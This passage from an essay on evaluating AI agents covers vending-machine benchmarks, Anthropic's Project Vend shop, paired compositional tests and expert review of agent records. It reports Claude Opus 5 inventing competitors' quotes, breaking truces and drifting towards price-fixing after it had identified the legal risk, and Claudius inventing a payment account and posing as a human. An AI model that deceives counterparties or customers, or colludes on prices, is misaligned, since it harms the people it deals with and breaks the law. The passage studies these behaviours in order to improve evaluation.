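The test also gives some evidence about persistence. On average, every model stopped selling before its run ended. Sonnet stopped after about 82% of the run and Gemini 2.0 Pro after about 16%. But a model may stop because it is confused about its stock, so stopping early doesn't prove that it lacks will in the modest sense.

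With only five runs per model, rankings depend heavily on how the runs are scored. Sonnet had the highest average, but o3-mini increased its net worth in four of its five runs and Sonnet in only three. The model finished with more cash than it started with in only one of those ten runs. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version scores only the cash balance after a simulated year, and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. Andon Labs, the company behind both versions, estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000.

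In another version, called the Arena, models run competing machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished first in the latest test, with an average of $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. This result can't be fairly compared with the $63,000, because competition lowers what any one machine can earn.

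### A shop with real customers

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its customers were Anthropic employees, who enjoyed trying to mislead it. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell harmful items, but it lost money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, told customers to pay into an account it had invented, and sold metal cubes for less than it paid for them. For about a day it also claimed to be a person who could make deliveries wearing a blue blazer.

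One failure was very similar to the one in the office move. An employee asked why Claudius offered staff a 25% discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could recognise the problem when someone raised it, but it didn't stick to its conclusion. A single question about pricing would have given a much better impression of its judgment.

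Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a procedure requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a customer. Anthropic also gave it customer records, the purchase price of each item, and an AI manager. The manager cut discounts by about 80% but approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused.

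Claudius and its manager still made mistakes. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them a 1958 law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered someone a job as a security officer at less than the minimum wage. Reporters who tested a version of Claudius in a newsroom got it to buy a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism.

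Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from better models, since the tools and instructions changed at the same time and employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. In a simulation, Anthropic could separate these causes by running the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools, but in the real shop it can't repeat the same day with the same customers.

### How far profit measures judgment

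When the score is profit, nobody has to decide in advance which choices are right, as most tests of judgment require. A shopkeeper can succeed with a strategy the test's builder never considered, and gets no credit for sounding wise. Profit also depends on hundreds of decisions that nobody prompts the shopkeeper to make.

But profit can rise without any improvement in the system's judgment. The shop worked better when Anthropic required Claudius to check prices before quoting them, but part of the judgment came from the people who had decided that checking mattered. The same would be true of the office move if the firm told its system to look for restrictions on the date.

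Scoring by profit can also reward decisions that a good manager would refuse to make. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 made up competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers and broke 11 truces with its rivals, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It identified price-fixing as a possible breach of American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements anyway. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found less price-fixing by that earlier model than by its predecessors, but also lower earnings, which a ranking by profit would count as a step backwards.

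It is unclear how well these results predict conduct in a real business. The models were instructed to make money, and a model that recognises a simulation may treat breaking a truce as a move in a game. However, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 justified its misbehaviour to itself, which would be strange if it considered everything allowed. Either way, evaluators can score conduct apart from performance. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven real machines with more than 500 users, describes monitoring how well agents do the job separately from how they misbehave.

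As for will in the stronger sense, Claudius chose its products and even the name of its business, but Anthropic chose the goal those decisions served.

### Testing the parts and the whole together

Roitblat's point that a correct answer doesn't prove which method produced it also applies to combining abilities. *Compositional Underdetermination in AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, describes this problem. An agent that succeeds may have learned reusable skills that it can recombine, or a routine that works only for tasks like those in the test. The paper treats two systems as behaviourally equivalent on a set of tasks if they get the same results on all of them. One system may combine abilities while an equivalent one doesn't, and no score on those tasks can distinguish them.

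Suppose two systems each find a workable date for 90% of office moves in which the lift is out of service until the 20th. One uses the landlord's message about the lift, while the other always books the van for the 25th because late dates usually cause fewer problems. Their pass rates don't show this difference. A firm could test both systems on a second copy of each move, identical except that the lift is working and the client wants the earliest possible date. The system that uses the message will now book the van for an earlier date, and the other will still choose the 25th. The share of pairs in which a system correctly changes its booking is evidence of whether its memory and planning are connected.

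The paper argues that anyone who claims an agent combines abilities should report this kind of diagnostic evidence alongside the agent's behaviour on the task. It proposes a minimum diagnostic for each place where a combination can fail, including planning, calling tools, retrieving information, keeping track of the situation and applying several safety rules at once. Existing benchmarks could adopt this reporting standard without new tasks.

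Research on other kinds of models supports the concern. *Disassociating performance from compositional feature learning* (2025) argues that some networks handle unfamiliar combinations of parts in one task without a strategy for combining them, because engineers built the necessary assumptions into the network or the task. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) adds that nobody can judge whether a model is recombining familiar parts without knowing which parts appeared in its training data, and in what contexts.

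A complete paired design would test the same system on each part, the whole task and the connection between them. Existing studies do some of this. Alazraki and colleagues compared separate steps with combined questions. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Everitt and colleagues used subtasks to predict the result on a whole task. These comparisons can reveal a composition gap, but explaining it requires further diagnostics.

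Component tests also help when the fault is more ordinary than a failure of integration. ComponentBench's *The UI interactions that still break computer-use agents* tests agents on 97 types of web page control, such as sliders and menus, because a failed workflow doesn't show which step broke. GPT-5 mini passed 87% of the tasks with one way of viewing the page and 49% with pixels alone. An office system might therefore understand the lift and still select the wrong day on the van company's calendar. A tester who saw only the booking could easily mistake this for poor judgment.

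Paired designs have two main weaknesses. They work only if the evaluator divides the task in a sensible way, and whoever writes the diagnostics has to guess which shortcuts a system might use. They also multiply the work. With 200 simulated moves, testing recall, conflict-spotting and the whole task, each in two versions, takes

$$200 \times 3 \times 2 = 1{,}200$$

runs, though most of them are short. A system that passes may still be using a shortcut that nobody thought of, but there are fewer shortcuts left that would explain its success.

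### Reading the whole record

Experts who read everything a system did can often find faults that no test builder anticipated. Backlund and Petersson did some of this. In the run where Sonnet earned the most, they noticed that when the machine was running low, it ordered new products instead of using what it had in storage, a mistake hidden by the profit. In the shortest run, the business's failure began with one wrong belief about a delivery, which a reader could learn from the record but not from the score.

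A reviewer can also separate a bad decision from bad luck. If the van breaks down on the morning of a well-planned move, pass-or-fail scoring counts the breakdown against the system, but an experienced mover wouldn't. The record can show that a system considered a fact and then ignored it, as Opus 5 did with competition law. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for evaluating agents this way, by observing, intervening in and interpreting their behavior instead of scoring only the outcome.

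Reviewing the output of these tests takes a long time. At half a minute per message, one Vending-Bench run of 2,000 messages would take a reviewer almost 17 hours to read, and five runs would take 83. GDPval's experts needed nearly two hours on average to review a single deliverable.

Reviewers also disagree, as when software maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged. More reviewers can help. If the correlation between any two reviewers' ratings is $r$, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ reviewers as

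$$\frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, four reviewers reach a reliability of 0.8, but they would need about 333 hours in total to read five long runs. Averaging removes individual slips and moods but not a bias that all the reviewers share, and it hides useful disagreement about what matters. If two movers would have waited for the lift and two would have paid for a crane, the evaluator should report both opinions instead of giving the plan half marks.

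Knowing the outcome can distort a reviewer's opinion of the decisions, so evaluators should hide the outcome until the reviewer has rated the decisions. They should also be careful with a system's stated reasons, which may not be what produced its actions. Some reasoning is hidden from evaluators. For example, the Provider Adapter that gave Astra its best scores works partly by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize can't see.

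Software could take over some of the reading. *AgentSuite* describes a tool that combines fixed checks with a language model to find errors in agent benchmarks, such as unclear instructions or wrong expected answers. The tool's findings closely matched those of expert reviewers. Flawed tasks can change how models compare, so correcting for them matters. But checking whether an instruction matches its expected answer is easier than deciding whether a manager should have trusted the landlord. Experts would have less to read if software flagged unusual moments and they reviewed only those, plus a random sample of the rest to find out what the software misses.

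### How the designs compare

The entries for business runs assume that evaluators look only at profit and sales, since reading the records would turn them into expert review.

| | Unfamiliar games | Long business runs | Paired tests | Expert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Integration** | Later levels require it, but the score mixes it with other abilities | Shows whether simple tasks hold together over time | Measures it most directly, if the task divides into parts | Can show where a system ignored what it knew |
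| **Judgment** | Whether a system sees what a game requires | Many unprompted decisions, but profit can reward bad ones | Whether a decision depends on the right facts | The quality of each decision, as far as reviewers agree |
| **Will as persistence** | Little, because the games are short | Good evidence, though confusion can look like giving up | Good evidence if the parts include a measure of effort | Can show when effort faded and suggest why |
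| **Will as choosing ends** | None, because a designer sets the aim | Very little, because the owner sets the aim | None in the existing designs | Some, if the system was free to choose |
| **Cost** | $315 to $905 per game for GPT-6 Astra | 5 to 10 hours per run in the 2025 version | Many more runs, most of them short | Around 17 hours of reading per long run |
| **Repeatability** | High, while the games stay private | Results vary widely in simulation, and nobody can repeat a real shop exactly | High | The record stays the same, but reviewers differ |
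| **Tracing a failure** | To a level, but not to a cause | Poor | Good for causes the evaluator thought to test | Good, though stated reasons can mislead |
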